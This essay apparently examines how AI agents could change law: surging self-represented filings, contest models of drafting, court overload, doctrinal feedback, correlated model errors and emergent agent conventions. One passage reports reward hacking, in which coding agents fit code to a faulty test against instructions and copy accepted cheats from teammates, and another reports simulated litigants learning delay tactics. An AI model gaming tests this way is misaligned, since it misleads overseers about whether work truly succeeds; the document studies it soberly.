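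Economic hardship is a more serious alternative explanation. Georgetown Law points out that household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But debt suits would mainly increase the number of self-represented defendants. In Shah and Levy's data, cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year in 2015–2022 to 3,896 in 2025, while those in which only the plaintiff lacked one roughly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167.

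Financial hardship could also lead plaintiffs to sue without a lawyer, but the evidence suggests its role is limited. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived because they couldn't pay fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. This doesn't rule out hardship, because the number of plaintiffs with waivers still rose as total filings grew, and people who can pay the $405 fee but not a lawyer may also be struggling.

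Self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, when chatbots played no part. Georgetown Law cites a 42 percent increase between 2008 and 2012. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts also compares the recent rise with the recession in an interview with Law360 Pulse, which puts the earlier increase at nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, based on official data. The periods differ, but even the larger figure is well below the recent increase, which took filings in 2025 to 79 percent above their long-run average.

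Weaker federal enforcement probably helps explain the 2025 figures. By October 2025, according to Georgetown Law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People who might once have relied on these agencies had more reason to sue themselves. Lawyers also filed more civil rights cases after ChatGPT's release, which could reflect more disputes just as easily as cheaper drafting. But weaker enforcement under the new administration doesn't explain the earlier rise in the self-represented share, from 11.4 to 14.5 percent, which came before it took office in January 2025.

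Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and can miss text that someone has reworded. The Stanford results support some of this scepticism. But Pangram apparently made only one mistake on 800 federal complaints from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal prose for AI writing. The test is weaker evidence about self-represented immigrants, because the archive contains few complaints by self-represented people. Any AI-written text that Pangram missed would make the true use of AI higher than the estimate. Court records show the rise in self-represented cases, so that finding doesn't depend on a detector.

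The remaining objection is that describing these litigants as a burden blames poor people for using the only help they can afford. Georgetown Law adds that companies also use AI to file debt-collection suits in bulk. Lawyers produce more paperwork than before too, and a person with a valid claim isn't at fault for bringing it. Shah and Levy call the Vermont applicants' cases legitimate. Even a justified claim takes a judge's time, though, so the objection matters mainly for how courts should respond to the volume. Limits aimed only at self-represented people would not affect companies that file in bulk.

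Cheaper drafting probably accounts for a substantial part of the increase, given when the increase began, its spread across the country and the growing signs of AI use in the documents. Nobody has measured how much of the increase it explains. As Tashea points out, the studies can't identify cases that people would not have brought without AI.

### When both sides have the tool

AI could increase the work in each case even if the number of cases stays the same. Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that litigation is adversarial, so the outcome depends on how good one side's work is compared with the other's. If AI lets both sides do more work, both may do it without changing who wins.

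A standard economic model of contests illustrates this. Suppose the sum at stake is 100,000, each page of argument costs 100 to produce, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. Each side does best to file 250 pages when the other does the same, so each spends 25,000 and has an even chance of winning. If AI cuts the cost of a page to 10, each side files 2,500 pages. Their spending and chances stay the same, but the judge has 5,000 pages to read instead of 500. In general, with stake J and cost per page c, each side files J/(4c) pages and spends J/4, whatever a page costs.

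Neither side can safely refuse the tool. In the model, if only the plaintiff had it, the plaintiff would file about 826 pages to the defendant's 83 and win 91 percent of the time. The model is crude, since judges don't decide by counting pages and can limit how many they accept. More argument can also help a judge reach the right answer, especially where one side previously had no way to make its case. But the incentive to use the tool is realistic wherever more argument might change the result.

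The federal data are consistent with a mild version of this. Shah and Levy found that early docket entries per case rose by 23 percent where both sides had lawyers and by 38 percent in self-represented cases, while results for self-represented litigants changed little. They warn that an arms race could push both figures much higher. But the figures don't show that one side was reacting to the other. Where both sides had lawyers, the increase can't be a reply to a self-represented opponent's chatbot-drafted filings, and it may just mean that lawyers draft more when drafting takes less work.

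Shah and Levy also worry about defendants that can't keep up, such as federal agencies with limited legal staff. Drafting papers with AI lowers a plaintiff's costs of suing an agency, but the agency's costs may not fall. The danger in this case is a backlog of unanswered claims rather than ever-longer exchanges.

### How close the courts are to overload

So far, federal courts as a whole have taken in the additional cases without taking longer to finish them. This is the best evidence against the overload view, but it doesn't show that courts could handle many more cases, because waiting times in a queue tend to rise slowly at first and then abruptly. In a simple model where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average time to finish one is proportional to 1/(capacity − arrivals). If a court can handle 100 cases a month, going from 80 to 90 new cases a month doubles that time, and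 going from 90 to 95 doubles it again.

Judges could also keep up by spending less time on each case, which would not appear in figures on how long cases take. Some already describe a heavy load. In Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a state judge in Washington says that self-represented people used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in twenty minutes. In the federal court in New Jersey, self-represented filings in the first eleven months of 2026 were more than 80 percent above their 2024 level, and the court had no more judges or staff.

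The federal court in Washington, D.C., seems less affected. Self-represented filings there have doubled since 2019, but the chief judge, James Boasberg, has not noticed a significant increase in his own cases. He finds AI-assisted filings somewhat more coherent, though sometimes longer and more convoluted. A clear complaint can save a judge time, so the workload may grow more slowly than the number of filings.

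Agents that file by themselves could add much more. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) quotes a 2023 warning by the writer Keith Porcaro that courts weren't ready for a world where anyone with a chatbot could file in bulk. The $405 fee still deters small claims in federal court, but many other classification institutions charge nothing. Suppose a consumer ombudsman handles 100,000 complaints a year. If a million people's agents each file one extra complaint a year about a late parcel or a wrong charge, the annual caseload rises to 1.1 million, even if every complaint is justified.

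The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* has already faced a similar overload. In February 2023, it temporarily stopped accepting stories after submissions rose to five times their usual number, which it attributed to AI. A court can't stop accepting cases in the same way, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

Delay might eventually limit demand by discouraging people who need a quick decision. But it would discourage a dismissed worker with rent to pay sooner than a company whose agents can leave thousands of claims pending at little cost. Overloaded judges might also explain their decisions more briefly. Agents would then have less to learn from each ruling, and their forecasts could get worse as more people came to rely on them.

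## The view that agents acting on predictions move the rules

A rule can change even if no unusual case reaches a court, because many legal tests depend on what people ordinarily do. For example, if buying agents routinely dropped accused suppliers, a judge might come to see doing so as reasonable. In the freezing argument, cautious agents keep a rule fixed because nobody tests it, but the same caution can change a rule that depends on ordinary conduct. Agents might also change rules by producing records that judges accept as proof of good behaviour, or by choosing which disputes end in a judgment.

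### When ordinary conduct sets the standard

The law professor James Gibson calls the first of these effects "doctrinal feedback". The original example, in Gibson (2007), *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, is about copyright. A filmmaker is shooting a documentary about lost factory jobs, and in one shot a former worker sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. US law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", but the test is so vague that the filmmaker can't be sure the shot qualifies. The filmmaker might have an 80 percent chance of winning in court, but losing could mean heavy damages, and a judge could halt the film before deciding the case. Insurers and distributors also want the filmmaker to get permission. So the filmmaker pays for a licence that the law probably doesn't require.

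Other filmmakers do the same, and within a few years a regular market in these licences exists. The most important factor in fair use cases is the effect on the copyright owner's market, and courts look at whether people already pay for this kind of use. The next filmmaker's chance of winning is therefore more like 20 percent. Similar uses that were once safe become doubtful, people start to buy licences for those as well, and copyright keeps expanding even though no legislature or court decided that it should.

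Accurate forecasts wouldn't necessarily stop this. If a licence costs 5,000 and losing in court would cost 100,000, an agent that correctly forecast a 20 percent risk of losing would still recommend the licence, because going without one would cost 20,000 on average. It would stop doing so only if the risk fell below 5 percent. Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, concluded that the original article had put too much weight on fear of risk, because the costs alone would push most people towards a licence. Gibson also admitted to advising clients to buy licences even in cases that looked winnable.

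Coordination can break the loop. In 2005, documentary filmmakers published a statement of the uses they considered fair, and their insurers accepted it, which Gibson had thought practically impossible. Judges have also resisted the loop. One federal appeals court held that copyright owners can't rule out fair use for parody, news reporting and the like merely by developing a market in licences. Gibson explains how copyright could grow through this loop but doesn't measure how much of its growth happened that way.

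Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, applies the idea to medicine. A doctor is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected, but orders an unnecessary ultrasound in case a jury later disagrees. Once most doctors do this, skipping the ultrasound looks negligent, so a doctor who wants a margin of safety orders a biopsy as well. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), US doctors report practising "defensive medicine" for fear of being sued.

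American courts have traditionally let doctors' customs almost completely define reasonable care in medicine, but judges in other negligence cases are freer to reject an industry's customs. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that courts must have the final say on which precautions are necessary.

Richard Posner and another legal scholar, Richard Epstein, prefer custom where the parties deal with each other by choice. Epstein argues that people who trade repeatedly have good reasons to find practices that suit both sides, and that they know more than a judge does. Gibson answers that people rely most on custom when the law is vague, which is also when fear of liability distorts what they do. A custom can therefore be universal and wasteful even if everyone has acted sensibly.

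The medical version may already be weakening. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, adopted a standard of care that custom informs but does not determine, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*.

### A limit that follows the traffic

Doctrinal feedback requires a rule that depends on actual conduct, and conduct that consistently departs from what the rule demands. Gibson imagines a speed limit that resets each day to the average speed of the previous day's traffic. A version in which the limit depends only partly on traffic shows how far a small habit can move a rule.

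Let T be the limit, which starts at 100, and let b be the weight that the authority gives to average speed. After each round,

new T = (1 − b) × 100 + b × (average speed).

If AI agents drive all the cars, predict the speed limit T correctly and stay 5 below it, the average speed is T − 5. The limit then stops moving at T = 100 − 5b/(1 − b). If the agents drive 5 above the limit instead, it stops moving at T = 100 + 5b/(1 − b).

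| Weight on conduct, b | Final limit, agents 5 below | Final limit, agents 5 above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 98.75 | 101.25 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 105 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 145 |

With b = 0.8, the limit falls from 100 to 96, then to 92.8 and 90.2, and approaches 80. If b is 1, the limit is set to the average speed, so it falls by 5 every round and never settles.

The same formula applies when the limit equals the average speed, agents drive a share b of the cars, and everyone else drives at 100 whatever the limit is. The agents' habit lowers the limit by 1.25 if they drive a fifth of the cars and by 20 if they drive four fifths. A slight preference can therefore move a rule a long way when most of the conduct comes from actors who share it.

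In this example, b is also the feedback strength. Because b is below 1, the process settles, as the theory of retraining predicts. But it can settle far from 100, even though the agents' predictions are correct in every round.

Whether agents would be too cautious or too bold depends on their incentives. Gibson relies on a study by John Calfee and Richard Craswell of how people respond to uncertain rules. People tend to do more than the law requires when extra care is easy and the penalty would be large, and less when a breach is profitable and they would probably get away with it. AI agents make many precautions very easy, such as a second check, a longer warning or a request for written consent, so for these the standard is more likely to drift upwards. But an agent that forecasts enforcement well might do less than the law requires, for example if it learned that the police ignore anyone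 driving below 105.

Better prediction could also reduce the drift, since the margin of 5 exists partly because the limit is uncertain. If agents could locate the limit precisely enough to stay only 1 below it, the limit would settle at 96 instead of 80 when b is 0.8. Developers who fear lawsuits or bad publicity might keep the wider margin anyway.

Gibson also points out that some human drivers are cautious and others reckless, so there may never be enough of either to move the standard. That protection would be weaker if many cars ran on the same model.

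### Procedures as proof of compliance

Companies can influence what a law means through their paperwork as well as through the conduct it regulates. The US civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. The statutes did not explicitly require these, and later research found many of them ineffective. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that lawyers and judges nevertheless came to see them as signs of compliance, so that employers helped define the law meant to regulate them. She called this legal endogeneity.

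*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won. The sample is roughly every fiftieth opinion, in chronological order, from about 51,000 district and appeal court opinions in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 types of policy, office and practice. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took a procedure as evidence against discrimination without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

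In a 2000 case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her, but the company's procedure required her to complain to that supervisor first. The court acknowledged this problem but still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do."

District court judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeal courts, the sample contains no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 percent of opinions. For each procedure that a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower. An employee with the sample's average chance of 43 percent would have had about a 20 percent chance if the judge deferred to one procedure. Deference was nearly as bad for the employee as a judge examining the procedure and finding it adequate.

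Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that judges might have reached their decisions on other grounds and cited the procedures afterwards. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Deference made the most difference among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees. It also made a difference in rulings that end a case before trial, where judges must not draw inferences against the employee. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because employers adopted more procedures over the same period, so their lawyers had more to cite.

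An agent that learned from these opinions would find that a documented procedure helps to predict a win for the employer, whatever the judge's reasons. It could then write policies, schedule reviews and record a justification for every dismissal at almost no cost to the employer. If most employers had such records, judges might become suspicious of employers without them, which would in effect turn a voluntary routine into a legal duty. The records would also be weaker evidence than before, because a formal review that takes managers' time shows at least some effort, while an automatically generated one might show none. Edelman's data end long before AI agents could do any of this, so applying the theory to such agents is speculative.

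### Choosing which disputes make law

Even if conduct and paperwork stayed the same, the parties could still influence precedent by choosing which cases to take to a ruling. In 1974 the law professor Marc Galanter argued that "repeat players", such as insurers and large landlords, have a lasting advantage over people who go to court once. A repeat player can settle cases that might set a precedent against it and fight those that might set a favorable one. Someone suing over a single injury has little reason to refuse a generous settlement for the sake of later victims. Krieger and colleagues describe Galanter's view that the "haves" come out ahead as commonplace and well supported by evidence.

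Two economic models from 1977, one by Paul Rubin and one by George Priest, gave a more hopeful account of selective litigation. Suppose a rule costs factories 10 million a year and saves their neighbours 4 million. The factories have more to gain from overturning the rule than the neighbours have from keeping it, so they challenge it often. If the courts replace it with a better rule, fewer people have a strong reason to challenge the new one. Good rules therefore last longer than bad ones, even if judges pay no attention to efficiency. Zywicki (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, calls these "demand-side" models because litigants, rather than judges, cause the law to change.

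This works only if both sides care about future cases. Suppose there are two rules, one favouring companies and one favouring consumers, and a judge decides each challenge to the current rule by tossing a coin. Consumers have one small dispute each, so they challenge the pro-company rule in only 5 percent of years. Companies challenge the pro-consumer rule in 40 percent of years. In the long run, the pro-company rule is in force 89 percent of the time (0.40 divided by 0.45), although the judge is neutral. Rubin (1982) stresses in *Common Law and Statute Law* that the parties with a stake in a rule drive these changes whether or not it would be efficient for them to win.

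AI agents could change both rates. If cheaper litigation led consumers to challenge the pro-company rule in 20 percent of years, that rule would be in force only 67 percent of the time. But an agent that serves one consumer faithfully will accept a good settlement, which leaves the rule unchallenged, while a company's agents can look for test cases.

Accurate forecasts make this strategy easier, because the company has to predict which cases would set a precedent in its favor. Judged cases are already an unrepresentative sample of disputes, and here the company would be selecting them deliberately. Consumers could respond by letting an association's agents pool their claims and pick test cases, as the filmmakers coordinated over fair use.

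### Searching for gaps

Agents might also find tactics that a rule permits but that its writers did not anticipate. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) tested this in a simulated lawsuit. Agents playing the plaintiff and the defendant chose from 13 abstract actions, such as requesting documents or offering to settle, and a simulated judge ruled on their motions. Some agents learned from experience, some relied on the now outdated language model GPT-4o, and some followed a simple hand-written strategy. The simulation produced sequences of permitted actions that served mainly to delay the case or run up the opponent's costs.

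This is weak evidence about real courts. Badhe used no court data and directly rewarded one of the agents for burdening its opponent, so it isn't surprising that the agent learned to do so. Harmful tactics didn't depend on learning and weren't a reliable way to win, since the hand-written strategy scored highest on the measure of such tactics and won least often. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced the tactics, but the average score on that measure hardly changed when the simulated judge became much readier to impose sanctions.

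If agents did find such gaps in practice, the rules could change in two ways. Officials might rewrite a rule, perhaps replacing a fixed number of document requests with a "reasonable" number, which would depend on what litigants usually do. Or they might do nothing, and lawyers would come to see using the gap as normal.

### Do people's expectations follow rulings?

A rule that depends on people's expectations could also reinforce itself if people expected whatever the courts had last decided. The best test of this concerns privacy. Under the US Constitution, police surveillance counts as a search if it violates a person's reasonable expectation of privacy. Judges and scholars have long worried that this standard is circular, because people might expect only as much privacy as earlier rulings gave them.

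Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), surveyed Americans before and after *Riley v. California*, a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Expectations of privacy rose after the ruling only among the 40 percent of respondents who had heard of it. The increase had vanished a year later and had not returned after two years. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that the circularity is weak and short-lived.

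This is good evidence against a fast loop through public opinion, because *Riley* was unanimous, clear and widely reported, and most rulings get far less attention. But it bears only on whether rulings change expectations. *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity* (Donelson, 2021) argues that the real worry is the broader one that courts will withhold protection because people's expectations have been improperly reduced.

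Technology could do this without any ruling. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the police needed a warrant to scan a house with a heat-sensing camera, at least where the technology was "not in general public use". Gibson infers that the protection could disappear once enough people own such cameras. Similarly, if millions of people let AI agents share their location and messages with shops and insurers, a court might conclude that nobody expects such information to stay private.

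The survey results might also not apply to AI agents. Most respondents hadn't heard of the ruling, and its effect on the rest didn't last. An agent could look up every relevant ruling and follow each one for as long as it remained law. Its conduct might then closely match the courts' rulings while its owner's opinions stayed the same. A judge would have to decide whether the agent's conduct or the owner's opinions counted as the public's expectation.

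### Which labels move most easily

Changes in conduct affect bright-line rules the least, so b is 0 for these rules in the formula. As Gibson notes, a speed limit of 55 is still formally 55 if everyone drives at 70, although public pressure might eventually lead the legislature to raise it. Agents can still affect how strictly the police enforce such a rule, as in the parking example. Clear rules also make it easier for agents to look for gaps, because an agent can check exactly what the wording allows.

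Standards such as "reasonable care" vary more. If a judge also considers independent evidence, such as studies of speed and accidents, the standard stays near its old position. If the judge simply defers to custom, little stops the standard from moving. Paperwork is likely to matter most where the judge has to assess something nobody can observe. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer in such cases, for example when they had to infer an employer's motives, and when the employee lacked clout. Repeat players also have the most room to shape the law through their choice of cases when standards are unsettled.

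Informal customs are the most easily changed this way, because no statute fixes them and no judge can declare that the whole community is wrong. If agents handled most of the correspondence in some trade and always replied within a minute, a person who took a day might begin to seem rude, even if nobody had wanted faster replies. Agents might also form conventions among themselves, which people would then encounter as established practice.

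People who keep their own standards slow this drift. They are the drivers in the formula who drive at 100 whatever the limit is, and the stable privacy expectations around *Riley* suggest there may be many of them. But their influence depends on how much they still do themselves. The limit settles at 95 if they drive half of the cars and at 55 if they drive a tenth.

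## Do AI agents predict and err alike?

The speed limit moved so far because all the agents kept the same margin. If half of them had driven 5 below the limit and half 5 above, it would have stayed at 100. The four views differ partly on which case is more realistic. If agents err independently, most of their mistakes cancel out, which favours the optimists. The freezing and drifting arguments depend on agents erring together, for example when both sides of a dispute trust the same outdated forecast, or when a whole trade becomes too careful. Overload also gets worse if thousands of agents misjudge the same type of claim.

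Two agents that both know the law will agree about it, so agreement between agents is a problem only if they are wrong in the same cases and in the same direction.

Suppose 10,000 agents each estimate what percentage of customers would disapprove of keeping an accused supplier, and each estimate is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average estimate is typically off by only 0.1 points. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, which means that half the variance of each error comes from a source all the agents share, the average is off by about 7 points. In general, for n agents with errors of typical size σ and correlation ρ, the typical error of the average is

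σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding agents shrinks the second term under the root but not the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses a related formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), for the number of independent judges that would give as much information as n correlated judges.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent agents |
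|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2 |

If the correlation between agents' actions is 0.5, a community watching 10,000 agents is in effect watching two very large actors. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of watching many agents.

Correlation also affects settlement, which depends on the gap between the two sides' estimates. In the earlier example, 16 of 100 disputes went to judgment. If the two sides' errors were independent in that example, and then became correlated at 0.5 while staying the same size, only about 8 disputes would go to judgment.

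### Why agents might share their errors

The legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that a few AI models could come to shape much of the law. The leading models perform notably better than the rest, so developers will probably build most legal agents on a handful of them. An agent that drafts statutes and an agent that writes judicial opinions might then run on the same model and bring the same values and oddities to both jobs. Kolt calls this risk a "legal monoculture". Agents that look different would act alike, and the rules they produced would be brittle because of shared weaknesses.

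Kolt writes about agents that make law, but the argument also applies to agents that predict it. It is based on reasoning about the market for AI models rather than on measurement, and on the assumption that future agents will resemble today's.

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest applicant still available on its list.

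If two firms hire in turn from the same applicants and both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the list. If it had ranked the applicants itself, it might have spotted someone the algorithm undervalued. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, although both would make better hires on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. The second condition is that the firm choosing second does better if its rival ranks applicants less accurately.

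The size of the harm is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't seem grave.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to courts, because a ruling isn't like an applicant whom only one firm can hire. Lawyers' choice of clients is a closer match. In the earlier example, a client with a new kind of claim had an over 60 percent chance of finding a willing lawyer by asking ten. If all ten used the same tool, and its errors were as large as the lawyers' own, asking ten would be no better than asking one, and the client's chance would fall to 9 percent.

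### How often language models make the same mistake

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. It included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, to avoid counting agreement on correct answers. In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

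Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If that pattern continues, agents will share more errors as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. This task is closer to classifying conduct, since reasonable people can disagree about the answer. For typical pairs of models from different companies, deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if each firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so part of the difference comes from models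 correctly giving them low ratings.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues asked AI judges to pick the better of two chatbot answers in 400 pairs from a general quality test and 300 pairs with human judgments about safety.

| AI judges | Accuracy, quality | Error correlation, quality | Accuracy, safety | Error correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |
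| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 67% | 0.25 |

The three judges in the top row come from different companies, yet by Hossain and colleagues' formula they provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On the safety pairs, a majority vote of the three was right 68 percent of the time, slightly below their average accuracy. The leading models' errors stayed about as correlated after adjusting for how hard the open-weight models had found each pair, so the correlation isn't only due to some pairs being hard for every model.

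Mixing different kinds of model helps make errors more varied. On the quality test, the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A market where some people use cheap or older models might therefore have more varied errors than one where everybody uses the best, though the cheap models would also make more errors.

Average error correlations can understate how often models all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.4. All 15 were wrong together on about 3 percent of questions, far more than a standard statistical model based on those correlations predicts. If the same happened with rulings, in some disputes no agent on either side would forecast the ruling correctly.

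Evidence on actual forecasts is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated, for probabilities on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But this measure is high even for forecasters who have nothing in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the shared outcome pulls both errors in the same direction. If half the events happen and two forecasters guess at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors correlate at 0.86.

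Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters on the website Metaculus had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT's release. Spiro found no effect, although the test could easily have missed a small one.

In at least one study, the leading models did not all err alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks, using an unusual measure of deviation, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations. Several other models had correlations of about 0.9 with each other.

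Content moderation labels are closer to what agents would have to predict. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that, when judging whether posts on the social network Bluesky were rude, models agreed with the platform's own label for 84 to 91 percent of posts, about as often as human moderators agreed with each other. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that models labelling harmful posts about US elections agreed with each other more than human annotators did. A majority vote of the models still did better than any single model, so their errors must have differed to some extent.

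Some apparent errors may also reflect real ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders on text classification. In the studies where human coders were more consistent, the models' agreement with a human fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the ambiguous texts. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests agents' forecasts will vary most where the community is undecided.

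### Conventions and cheating among agents

Agents that start out different can become more alike by reacting to each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and didn't know it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

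The winning letter was partly predictable, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only Q and M, 50.8 percent of agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M in their first game, which is consistent with chance. By the third game, 56.3 percent chose M, because the agents reacted differently to successes and failures depending on the letter. Further games reinforced M's lead. A developer who tested agents one at a time would have missed this bias.

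Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. The required share ranged from 2 percent, or about one agent in 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. In groups based on Llama 3.1, the weaker convention collapsed without any such agents. A company might therefore be able to change a custom in some populations with a few agents that never switch, but fail in others even with a majority.

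The letters were meaningless and equally good, so no agent could be wrong about them. Every group also consisted of copies of a single model, and those models are now old. Critics have argued that the models might have been repeating patterns from their training data. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

Rule-breaking can spread too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on agents solving programming problems. One of the tests that checked each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Teams shared a record of their members' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted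 them. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

This setup resembles a community with a clear written rule and an institution that wrongly labels a breach of it acceptable. Most agents followed the label. Their odds of copying the same cheat were about 22 times higher when the record showed it as accepted than when the record showed it as rejected, showed that the acceptance had been reversed, or had no label.

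Agents still often copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. One possible reason is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the faulty test. A regulator that publishes the details of a violation to condemn it might likewise teach agents how to commit it.

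Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied an accepted one. If the same holds for rulings, correcting a mistaken one may not undo its effect on agents that have already learned from it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour, rising from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. But on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating had not become a lasting habit.

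The models differed widely. With one accepted cheat on record, 86 percent of GPT-4.1 agents and 58 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the other results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them concern programming, where a cheat is easy to copy and brings an immediate reward.

### Copying habits along with norms

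An agent that learns by watching a community also has to work out which behaviour the community enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small community that debated exam questions. Two established agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. A newcomer that broke the norm received the reply "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms so that agents couldn't rely on their training.

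Newcomers that only remembered earlier debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even with help from a leading model. They did better with an extra component that inferred the norm or edited their messages to fit it. Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the versions that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most quirks. One version concluded that every message had to contain four different markers, although the community enforced only one.

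Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether agents would also copy less, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Nearly all versions got worse at both following the norm and answering the questions, apparently because they kept copying the quirks. But the newcomer was always the same small model, Gemma 3 4B, and all the debates used one set of exam questions.

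Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that stronger models were more selective. In their simulation, a newcomer agent moves around a place such as a café or a post office, where five to nine other agents follow one of 50 hidden norms, such as which door to use or how to queue. A red X appears over any agent that breaks the norm. After 200 steps, the newcomer must complete new tasks using whatever it has concluded about the norm.

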